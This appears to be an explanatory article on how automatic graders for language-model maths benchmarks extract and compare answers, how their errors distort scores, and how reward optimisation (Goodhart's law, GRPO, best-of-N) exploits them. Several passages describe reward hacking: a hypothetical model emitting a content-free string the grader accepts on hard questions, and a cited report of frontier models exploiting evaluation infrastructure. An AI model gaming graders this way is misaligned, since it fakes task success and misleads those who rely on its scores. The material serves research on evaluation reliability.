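# When automatic graders reward the format of an answer instead of its correctness

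## What does an automatic grader check?

An automatic grader is a program that marks a language model's written response correct or incorrect. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, use graders to convert thousands of free-text responses into one accuracy figure. One common training method also uses the grader's verdicts to determine which attempts the model learns to repeat. Most research on graders concerns mathematics, where a question usually has a single short answer.

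For such questions, the grader looks in the response for a match to a stored reference answer and does not work through the problem itself. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the usual design as a program that extracts a piece of the response, normalises it and compares it with the reference, and notes that each step can fail in its own way. The verdict is therefore a proxy for correctness that depends on where the model puts the answer and what notation it uses, as well as on the answer itself.

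### From prompt to verdict

Grading starts with the prompt, which usually specifies how the model should present its answer. In a GSM8K task file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the prompt instructs the model to put its final answer in a box on the last line. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The box is made with `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around its contents, and it is the usual place for final answers in mathematics evaluations. Other graders have required a fixed sentence. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, responses to hard competition problems had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct."

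The model then writes its reasoning and, normally, an answer. Some models on the leaderboard didn't follow the instruction and introduced their answers in other words, so the grader extracted nothing and marked the response wrong, even when the answer was right.

The answer extractor is the part of the grader that finds the final answer in the text. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier*, part of a library for training models, shows how a grader extracts and scores an answer. By default, the code searches only the last 300 characters of the response for "Answer:" and extracts the rest of the line after the last occurrence. It then normalises the extracted string to remove trivial differences of notation. It discards everything up to the last equals sign, deletes spaces, dollar signs and a list of words such as "hours" and "degrees", and removes the commas from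 whole numbers. It normalises the reference answer in the same way. The response scores 1 if the two resulting strings are identical and 0 otherwise.

A response with no "Answer:" line scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, because the code fills the gap with a placeholder that matches no real reference. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) follows the same convention when comparing extraction rules. So does Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but some of its graders also record in a separate field that a response broke the expected format, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. Without such a record, readers can't tell from the accuracy figure how many of the rejected responses contained an answer.

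### Finding the answer

Many extractors look for the last boxed answer. NVIDIA's code has an option that searches backwards for the final `\boxed{` and counts braces until the box closes. This option skips normalisation and reads only the last 100 characters, so a correct boxed answer followed by a long closing remark scores 0.

A looser rule takes the last number in the text, wherever it appears. XTuner, another training library, offers this as the "flexible" alternative to a "strict" rule that accepts only a number after four hash signs. The flexible rule can recover answers from ordinary prose, but its search pattern treats full stops and commas as parts of a number. A response that ends "The answer is 72." therefore yields "72.", which does not equal a reference of "72". The pattern also takes only the 2 from "1/2".

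On multiple-choice benchmarks, the extractor looks for a letter, either after a phrase such as "the answer is" or near the end of the text. Jo and colleagues applied five such rules to the same outputs on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. On one response, the phrase rule found nothing. A version that matched more phrasings extracted an answer from the middle of the model's reasoning and missed the formatted conclusion because LaTeX commands surrounded it. The rule that takes the last single capital letter returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in one option's text. A rule that looked for an option label near the end recovered the model's answer.

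Most of these rules use the last match rather than the first, because conclusions follow reasoning and a model may correct itself. Extractors can also try several rules in turn. Math-Verify, Hugging Face's grading library, starts with the most specific answer formats and works towards the most general, according to its documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. By default it returns the first candidate it can parse as mathematics.

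### Comparing it with the reference

String match is the simplest comparison, but it can easily reject a correct answer that is written differently from the reference. Even after NVIDIA's normalisation, "1/2" does not match the LaTeX fraction `\frac{1}{2}` or "0.5".

Symbolic checkers convert both answers into algebraic expressions, often with the Python library SymPy, and test whether the expressions are equal. This covers far more notations, but the conversion can fail and the test can be too narrow. The leaderboard's old grader used SymPy and still treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. Xin measured such failures by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so every rejection was an error. Four widely used rule-based checkers, which extract and compare answers by fixed rules (string matching or algebra), accepted between 53.8% and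 95.2% of the rewrites. In one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These figures don't give the error rates on real responses, because models don't produce all the rewrites equally often. Xin also found that one checker accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000, because it tolerated a difference of one part in 10,000 between numbers.

An LLM judge uses a large language model (LLM) instead of comparison rules to decide whether a response matches the reference answer. The judge prompt in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instructs the model to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equivalent but to be strict about numerical values and signs. Judges can also use context. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as a pair that rule-based checkers struggle to match. However, as *AutoVerifier* (2026)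 points out, a judge's criteria stay inside the model, whereas anyone can inspect a rule library.

The judge's output is also free text, so the grader needs another extractor to read it. In Inspect, the judge ends its assessment with "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I", and a search pattern extracts the last such grade (UK AISI, *Model Grading*). The judge's sampling is usually somewhat random, so a borderline response can pass in one run and fail in the next.

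Some graders combine rules and judges. Huang and colleagues consult a judge only after a rule-based checker rejects a response. A grader from Hazy Research, a Stanford group, calls the language model first and uses extraction and normalisation only if that step fails.

### One question, five responses

The table below is a constructed example. It uses the question "Someone tosses a fair coin twice. What is the probability that both tosses show the same side?", with the reference answer 1/2. The box-only string checker accepts only the exact characters "1/2" in the last boxed answer. The last-number checker takes the last number anywhere in the text and compares its value with the reference. Unlike XTuner's pattern, it reads a fraction as one number. The judge's verdicts are examples of what a judge might return, and a different model or prompt could produce others.

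| Response | In fact | Box-only string checker | Last-number checker | LLM judge (possible verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two of the four outcomes match: `\boxed{1/2}`" | correct | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| "Two of the four outcomes match, so the answer is 0.5" | correct | rejects (no box) | accepts (reads 0.5) | accepts |
| "One of the four outcomes matches: `\boxed{1/4}`" | incorrect | rejects | rejects | rejects |
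| "The answer is 1/4 or 1/2" | incorrect | rejects (no box) | accepts (reads 1/2) | rejects |
| "Let's solve this step by step." | incorrect | rejects (no box) | rejects (no number) | accepts |

A false positive is an incorrect response that the grader accepts. The last-number checker produces one when it accepts "1/4 or 1/2", which doesn't commit to an answer. A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects. The box-only checker produces one when it rejects the 0.5 in prose. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) explains that the two rates have different denominators, since the false positive rate is a share of the incorrect responses and the false negative rate is a share of the correct ones. The box-only checker has a false negative rate of one in two and a false positive rate of zero. The last-number checker and the judge each have a false negative rate of zero and a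 false positive rate of one in three.

Two of the five responses are correct, so the true accuracy is 40%. The box-only checker gives a score of 20%. The other two graders each give 60%, but they mark different responses as correct. The choice of grader can also change a real model's score by tens of points, as Hugging Face saw when it replaced the leaderboard's grader.

A grader can be strict or lenient about form and, separately, about content. It is strict about form if it accepts an answer only in a prescribed place or layout, and lenient if it accepts the answer anywhere. It is strict about content if it requires a close match with the reference, and lenient if it accepts answers that differ from the reference in substance. The box-only checker is strict about both, and would reject 0.5 even inside a box. The last-number checker is lenient about form and fairly strict about content,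 and it makes its one error because it doesn't take into account the words around the number. The judge is lenient about form in every row, and in the last row it is also lenient about content.

A grader can also be strict about format but lenient about content. NVIDIA's default rule requires an "Answer:" line, but its normalisation deletes units, so "3 hours" and "3 minutes" both become "3" and count as equal. A model could therefore lose credit for a correct answer that isn't on the "Answer:" line, or get credit for an answer with the wrong units.

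Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on responses from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard of correctness. More than 99% of the responses the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct ones. LLM judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on 500 competition problems in which a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while an LLM judge had a false positive rate of 33.6%. The survey also cites cases in which judges approved empty responses. There are exceptions to this pattern, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type.

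### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same verdict to train a model. The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to one prompt, and each receives a reward of 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains a common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which evaluates each response only against the others to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which is positive for responses to reinforce and negative for responses to suppress. If the five responses in the table form one group, the box-only checker gives the boxed 1/2 an advantage of +2.0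 and every other response −0.5, including the correct 0.5 in prose. The last-number checker gives "1/4 or 1/2" an advantage of +0.82, the same as the two correct responses. If a grader accepts or rejects the whole group, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Some training code explicitly rewards format. By default, the grader in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* gives 1.0 for a correct answer between the expected tags, 0.1 for a wrong answer between them, and 0 for a response without the tags.

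## Why does a score drift from correctness once it is optimised?

A grader's score is evidence of correctness for the kinds of responses on which someone has compared the two. Optimising the score changes which responses appear, and for the new ones the score may be less closely related to correctness, or unrelated to it. Economists met the same problem, usually called Goodhart's law, with policy targets long before language models existed.

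### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed that predictive relationships in monetary policy broke down most severely for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He later called this a humorous throwaway line, in an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018). The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* attributes it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and her article on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). Strathern's version omits "tend to", so read literally it would make every benchmark useless as soon as developers competed on it.

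*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which the relationship between a goal and its proxy fails. The goal, G, is what someone wants, and the proxy, M, is what that person can observe and act on. For a grader, G is correctness and M is the verdict.

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for noise that happens to raise it. Suppose a developer tries twenty prompts, each of which produces exactly 200 correct responses to 500 questions, and the grader errs at random on 5% of responses. Every prompt should score about 41%, but the best of the twenty will typically score about 43%. The developer loses nothing by choosing that prompt, since all twenty are equally accurate, but will overestimate its accuracy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with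 any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount the score for noise. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the original law was about this effect.

In the extremal kind, selection pushes responses outside the range in which anyone has observed how the score relates to correctness. A team might test an LLM judge on complete solutions and find that it approves few wrong ones. Selection for the judge's approval could then favour responses that contain only an opening line, which never occurred in the test. The relationship can also change abruptly at a boundary, which is harder to anticipate than noise. For example, the tolerance of the checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 makes no difference to whole-number answers until the reference reaches 10,000.

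In the causal kind of drift, someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, without improving the goal. If capable models both solve more problems and follow formatting instructions better, boxed answers and correct answers will occur together. Training a weak model to box every answer then raises its score from a grader that reads only boxed answers, because more of its correct answers count, but the model solves no more problems than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example involving reward models, which assign responses numerical scores in place of a human rater. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

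The adversarial kind involves a second agent with different goals, such as a company that knows which grader a leaderboard uses and tunes its model's answer format to that grader. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A policy rewarded by a grader is in a similar position to the breeders, although it's debatable whether a policy counts as an agent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do that. Frontier models have since exploited evaluation infrastructure instead of completing the intended task, according to a report by the evaluation organisation METR, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

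Ulurmak and Kurban also warn that a symptom doesn't identify the mechanism. A judge that approves an empty solution could be an extremal, causal or adversarial case, depending on how the empty solution was produced. The difference matters because discounting a score for noise doesn't address a response that someone wrote to exploit the grader.

### Measured accuracy and true accuracy

Simple arithmetic shows how a score can rise while correctness falls. Let a be the true accuracy, t the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, and f the false positive rate. Correct responses make up a share a of the total and contribute t·a to the score. Incorrect responses make up the remaining 1 − a and contribute f·(1 − a). The measured accuracy m is the sum:

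m = t·a + f·(1 − a)

With a = 0.40, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, m is 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41, which is close to the true value of 0.40. Suppose the model then replaces a random half of its responses with a fixed string that contains no answer but that the grader accepts 60% of the time.

| Kind of response | Share before | Share after | Acceptance rate | Contribution to m before | Contribution to m after |
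|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.190 |
| Ordinary incorrect | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Content-free string | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.410 | 0.505 |

The score rises by almost ten points while true accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The false positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.39, although nobody has changed the grader. Anyone who still assumed a rate of 0.05 would infer from the new score that true accuracy was about 0.51.

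A score drifts from correctness because f, the fraction of incorrect responses that the grader accepts, depends on which incorrect responses the model writes. If those responses fall into several patterns, f is the sum of each pattern's acceptance rate multiplied by its share of the incorrect responses. The shares depend on the model, even though the acceptance rates depend on the grader. An audit on a fixed set of responses therefore measures f only for that set, and the result may not hold for another model or for the same model after more training.

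The string can also raise the model's score while scoring worse than a correct answer, because it only has to score better than the model's genuine attempt. If the model solves a question with probability p, the grader accepts a genuine attempt with probability 0.05 + 0.90p, which is less than the string's 0.60 whenever p is below about 0.61. To maximise its score, a model would solve the easy questions and write the string on the hard ones.

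Both error rates vary with the responses in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that works without reference answers. As the models it graded became stronger, its false positive rate, the share of incorrect responses it accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Gupta and Joshi hypothesise a similar shift in graders that compare an answer with a reference, though those graders have an easier task.

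### Random and systematic errors

Whether a model can raise its score in this way depends on what triggers the grader's errors. Gupta and Joshi, following Egashira and colleagues, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, while a systematic error depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to write a keyword, but it can't learn to write responses that fall into a random 5%, because they have no feature in common.

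For random errors, a single number describes the effect on training. A correct response earns an average reward of t and an incorrect one an average reward of f. The difference between them is

J = t − f = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

When the grader's errors are random, GRPO removes f by subtracting the group mean, which leaves, on average, a perfect grader's signal multiplied by J. The grader in the example starts with a J of 0.90. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and when J is negative the grader rewards mistakes more than correct answers. Using a simplified model of training, Rad and colleagues predicted that the policy would learn at a rate proportional to J when J is positive, drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. Their code-generation experiments matched this prediction.

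The factor is exact only for mean subtraction, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor. Graders with the same J can also do different amounts of damage. In Rad and colleagues' experiments at J = 0.3, the policy ended at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and at 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

The larger limitation is the assumption that errors depend only on correctness. After the model in the example has adopted the string, f is 0.39 and J is 0.56. Under that assumption, learning would be somewhat slower but still in the right direction. But the string scores 0.60 on average and a genuine attempt scores 0.41, so training would favour the string.

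### Choosing, sampling and training

A developer can optimise a score in three ways. The mildest is to choose the highest scorer from a limited number of models or prompts. Each candidate's score is an average over hundreds of questions, so random errors largely cancel. In the twenty-prompt example, they inflated the winner's score by only about two points. But averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If one prompt makes the model lay out its answers in a way the grader accepts more often, that prompt will beat an equally accurate one, and a larger benchmark will only make the result look more certain.

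Best-of-N selection samples N responses to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how strongly this concentrates on extreme scores. At N = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution. They write the expected true quality of the winner as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Let u be a response's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1, so the result depends increasingly on the highest-scoring responses. A reward model can therefore rank responses well overall and still select bad ones if the few it scores highest are bad.

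A yes-or-no grader gives every accepted response the same score, so with enough samples the winner is a random accepted response. If the model in the example has a 40% chance of solving each question, selection works very well before the string appears, because an accepted response is correct with probability 0.38/0.41, or 93%. Once half the responses are the string, that probability falls to 0.19/0.505, or 38%. On a question that the model solves only 1% of the time, 16% of accepted responses are correct even without the string, because the grader accepts 5% of wrong attempts and almost all attempts are wrong.

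Training can turn a pattern found in one response in a thousand into the usual response, as has happened in several training runs, whereas selection can only pick from what the model already writes. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do essentially the same job, and describes earlier attempts to train translation and summarisation models directly on metrics that count the words a text shares with a reference. These models could produce text that scored highly but wasn't fluent. Using metrics that compare meaning instead reduced the problem significantly.

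### The size of rare errors

In formal models of over-optimisation, more pressure can eventually make the result worse or merely stop improving it. These models again usually treat the proxy as the goal plus an error, and the outcome depends on how rare very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find only a very weak Goodhart effect when errors follow a normal distribution, in which large values are extremely rare. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the effect is strong, meaning that among the highest proxy values, a higher proxy goes with a lower goal.

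Gui and colleagues find a similar division for best-of-N selection, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the quality of the selected response keeps rising slowly towards the maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls exponentially with size, it levels off above the average. With heavier tails, any early gains disappear and the selected response ends up no better than a randomly chosen one. An extreme score can come from a good response or from a large error. When large errors are very rare, a good response is the more likely explanation, because it needs a smaller error to reach that score. With a heavy tail, a slightly larger error is almost as likely as a smaller one, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

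It is a strong assumption that a grader's errors are independent of response quality. If errors vary most among bad responses, those responses get the most extreme scores, and even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than picking at random. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this failure, the scores still had a rank accuracy of 0.828. A judge might well behave like this if its verdicts are more erratic on malformed responses than on ordinary solutions.

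These results concern numerical scores. A single yes-or-no verdict can't be wrong by a huge amount, so its error has no tail. The comparable danger with such verdicts is a type of incorrect response that the grader accepts more often than it accepts the model's genuine attempts.

It's also hard to predict when a decline will begin. A fault that affects only the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N approaches 1,000, and Gui and colleagues show that no finite pool of responses can rule out a decline when N is larger than the pool. Because of such limits, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that real objectives are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a harmless outcome, so the strong effect is plausibly the default. They are concerned with general-purpose AI under very strong optimisation, and their argument relies more on the lack of a guarantee than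 on measured declines.

Measured declines in correctness from best-of-N selection are fairly rare. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response. All six were in code generation, and none in mathematics. In the worst case, choosing the top-scoring response of 32 instead of a random one lowered correctness by 17 percentage points.

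They did find a decline in mathematics when the reward model, Tulu-3 8B, scored answers without the questions. They generated 256 responses to each of 500 competition problems. Correctness peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower by N = 256. The decline was no longer statistically clear when they kept the question's place in the conversation but masked its content. The missing question therefore doesn't explain the result by itself, and the changed chat layout may have contributed.

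### When an imperfect grader is good enough

If a grader's errors are random, its score can remain useful even under heavy optimisation. Measured accuracy is m = f + J·a, where a is true accuracy, f is the rate at which the grader passes wrong answers, and J is the rate at which it passes correct answers minus f. As long as f and J stay fixed and J is positive, a higher score always means higher true accuracy. The response most likely to pass is also correct, so even unlimited optimisation pushes the model towards correct answers.

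Training experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, leaving J at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.85% with correct rewards. When they reversed half the rewards, making J zero, the model learned nothing. Some systematic errors are also fairly harmless, because the policy can't use them to gain reward. In a study by Zhang, unit tests that let some wrong programs pass raised the training reward by 8.37 points. Accuracy on held-out tasks barely changed, and the problem didn't grow over 800 training steps.

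The tolerance varies widely between models and set-ups. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole response groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Part of the robustness may come from the model, since a related Qwen model improved on the same mathematics benchmark even with random rewards.

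Most of this evidence comes from errors that researchers injected at random, but real graders' errors are often not random. For instance, a model can control the whitespace and punctuation that caused one checker's errors in Xin's audit. Gupta and Joshi also cite a measurement of rule-based graders in which errors on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though question difficulty may explain part of that. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce an error. A false positive rate of 1% can therefore be more dangerous than one of 20% if the 1% comes from a phrase that the model can include in any response.

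## How far can a score move when the model's outputs stay the same?

A grader's errors can change a score substantially even before anyone optimises against them. Researchers measure this by running several graders on the same stored responses, so any difference between the scores comes from the graders. In a case from May 2026, the scores differed by 78 percentage points.

### Three graders, 4,000 responses

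The case comes from *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a post by the developers of a method for shortening models' reasoning. They sampled eight responses from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The post calls Qwen3-8B a "base" model, which usually means one trained only to predict text. "Starting model" is a better name because Alibaba had already trained it to reason and to box its answers.

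The prompt asked for a last line of the form "Answer: …". Because of its earlier training, the model usually boxed its answer and often left out the "Answer:" line.

The first grader works like NVIDIA's default rule, which string-matches whatever follows "Answer:" near the end of the response. It accepted 18.55% of the responses. The second grader does the same, but if it finds no "Answer:" line, it string-matches a boxed answer instead. This raised the score to 78.15%. The third grader, Math-Verify with its default settings, searches the full response and checks algebraically whether the two answers are equal. It accepted 96.35%.

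The post gives examples of answers that only Math-Verify matched:

| Reference answer | Model's boxed answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| `1/2` | `0.5` | decimal instead of fraction |
| `\sqrt{8}` | `2\sqrt{2}` | simplified root |
| `(x-1)^2` | `x^2 - 2x + 1` | expanded square |

The post attributes the last 18.2 points to algebraic comparison. Some of the increase could instead come from Math-Verify's own extraction rules, but results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) support the post's explanation. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so their notation varies little. The boxed fallback added more than 60 points on AIME in both years tested, while switching to Math-Verify added only 2.5 points for 2024 and 1.3 for 2025.

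The highest of the three scores may not be the true accuracy, because nobody labelled the responses by hand. Algebraic comparison can also be too lenient. If a problem asks for the factorised form of x² − 2x + 1, a model could copy the expression from the question and Math-Verify would accept it, as the last row of the table shows. But such questions are a small part of most benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers. The true accuracy is therefore probably much closer to 96.35% than to 18.55%.

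The extraction loss depends on how the model is run. In an earlier post, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with their long "thinking" phase switched off. Across three benchmarks, the "Answer:" rule missed a correct boxed answer in 18.1% of the 4B model's responses, 9.5% of the 8B model's and 2.7% of the 32B model's. The rate fell with model size, perhaps because larger models adapt better to an unfamiliar instruction.

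Sang and colleagues also changed the prompt. On MATH-500, the 4B model scored 81.0% with the boxed-answer prompt and grader, and 39.1% with the "Answer:" prompt and grader. The model wrote new responses for each prompt, so the gap reflects both the prompt and the grader. Sang and colleagues attribute the part of the gap that extraction doesn't explain to weaker reasoning under the "Answer:" instruction. But their correction recovered only boxed answers that the rule had missed, not correct answers on an "Answer:" line that failed the exact string match, so differences in notation may also explain some of the remainder.

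Other comparisons on stored responses found smaller effects. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), three plausible extractors gave scores from 54.59% to 90.37%, and the experiment didn't establish which was right. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports 43.0% with string matching and 50.0% with algebraic comparison of boxed answers, a difference of 14 problems out of 200. Gupta and Joshi cite shifts of up to 10 points from extraction alone on MATH, the benchmark from which MATH-500 is drawn.

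Sometimes the score doesn't move at all. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) extended its parser during the experiment to handle ratios and grouped digits, then rescored all 804 outputs, and no verdict changed. All 792 outputs in the main experiment had followed the required format, so a better parser had little to correct. The two versions of the parser were similar, which made this a mild test, but the result suggests that the grader matters less when the model reliably uses the expected format.

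### A gain of 66 points or a loss of 3

The developers in the May 2026 case then trained Qwen3-8B to write shorter responses. They told a copy of the model to be concise and trained the original, without that instruction, to imitate the copy. The training objective didn't reward correct answers or any particular answer format. After 100 steps, the average response had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens (word fragments) to 2,050.

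| Grader | Starting model | After brevity training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" rule, string match | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.4 |
| Same, with boxed fallback | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.6 |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.4 |

Training led the model to use less LaTeX decoration and, in many responses, to write only an "Answer:" line with no box. The post attributes the first grader's gain mainly to the plainer notation, which a string match handles better, but its figures suggest that the "Answer:" line mattered more. The boxed fallback added 59.6 points before training and 0.7 afterwards, so by then almost every answer the string match could accept was on an "Answer:" line.

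The same change lowered the Math-Verify score. If an answer isn't in a box or other LaTeX, Math-Verify's default rules recognise only numbers and arithmetic expressions that begin with a digit. Some MATH-500 answers are instead people's names or option letters. A response ending "Answer: Evelyn" therefore scored 0, even if Evelyn was correct and the model had followed the prompt exactly.

To recover these answers, the developers added a second extraction pass, which takes the text after "Answer:", puts it in a box and runs Math-Verify again. The grader accepts the response if either pass succeeds. This recovered 129 of the trained model's 4,000 responses and raised its score to 96.2%. The second pass added at most 0.73 points to the starting models' scores, so the 8B model's loss shrank from 3.4 points to less than one.

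With Math-Verify alone, the larger Qwen3-14B's score fell 3.5 points after training, from 94.53% to 91.00%. The second pass adds 5.47 points to the score after training, which turns the loss into a gain of between 1.2 and 1.9 points. A reader who saw only one grader's scores could misjudge whether training had helped, as well as how much.

Accepting either pass also has a drawback, because a response with 4 in the box and 5 on the "Answer:" line passes if either number is correct. This hardly matters for a model that repeats the same answer in both places, but the developers also use this grader to filter responses during training, and that filtering could favor a habit of giving two different answers.

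### A reshuffled leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard shows how a format mismatch can affect a ranking. In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the grader on the leaderboard's mathematics section with Math-Verify and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The section contains 1,324 of the hardest problems in MATH. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, or about 61 problems per model.

The increase was very uneven. Qwen models' scores more than doubled and DeepSeek models' almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually boxed their answers, but the old grader looked only for the sentence beginning "Final answer is". NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, and almost all the models just below them were derived from Qwen. In the overall ranking, which includes other subjects, the top four kept their places, but many models rose 200 places or more.

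Scores rose most in algebra and prealgebra, by 8.27 and 6.93 points, and some models gained nearly 90 points on these topics. Hugging Face thinks this is because algebra answers are often sets or matrices, which the old grader couldn't handle properly.

The old scores partly measured whether a model followed the format shown in its prompt. Each prompt included five worked examples that ended with the required sentence, so a model that answered in another way had failed to follow a pattern it had just seen. That is reasonable to measure, but the leaderboard presented the scores as mathematical ability. For the models whose scores tripled, the old score was a poor measure of that ability.

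The new grader, Math-Verify, also has faults. Hugging Face's table of repaired cases lists "4" as the answer extracted from a boxed 41, which is either a typing error or a mistake by Math-Verify. The table also shows "100%" converted to 1, which is mathematically correct but leads to a rejection if the reference is stored as 100. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* reports that Math-Verify converted "10%" to 0.1 and rejected it because the reference was 10.

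### The same library, configured twice

To identify a grader, you need to know its configuration as well as its library. Two of the four checkers that Xin tested on rewritten reference answers were configurations of Math-Verify. The default configuration, which looks for LaTeX, accepted 79.9% of the rewrites, while the one restricted to plain expressions accepted 53.8%. They disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs of reference and rewrite. Both rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop followed it.

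A string normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work had the best result, 95.2%. This seems to conflict with the Qwen3 case, where string matching gave a score 18 points lower than Math-Verify did. The difference is partly because Xin counted a rejection against a checker only if the checker was designed to cover that kind of rewrite. The normaliser's rejections of every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction therefore didn't count. About half of the rewrites also changed only whitespace or punctuation, which a normaliser easily removes, but it rejected 35.1% of rewritten square roots and 25.4% of switches between fractions and decimals. A checker's rank in the audit therefore doesn't predict its rank on responses from a model that varies its notation more than its punctuation.

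The fourth checker tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra. It never rejected a correct rewrite that it could process, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of all correct rewrites. An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish crashes from rejections, although the two need different repairs.

This checker's numerical step also causes the off-by-one error, because it allows a difference of one part in 10,000. Xin changed whole-number references by one and ran all four checkers on the results. Three rejected every wrong answer. The fourth rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. For a reference of 95,200, the correct answer to one salary problem in GSM8K, the tolerance would cover every whole number within 9 of it. The checker's overall false positive rate on these tests was 16.0%, but that rate depends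 on how many large references the sample contained, and it would be zero on AIME.

### What human readers make of the same responses

Comparing graders reveals disagreement, but someone has to read the responses to determine which grader is right. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025). They ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a corrected version of MMLU. Four annotators then read 1,000 of the responses and recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had made no valid choice.

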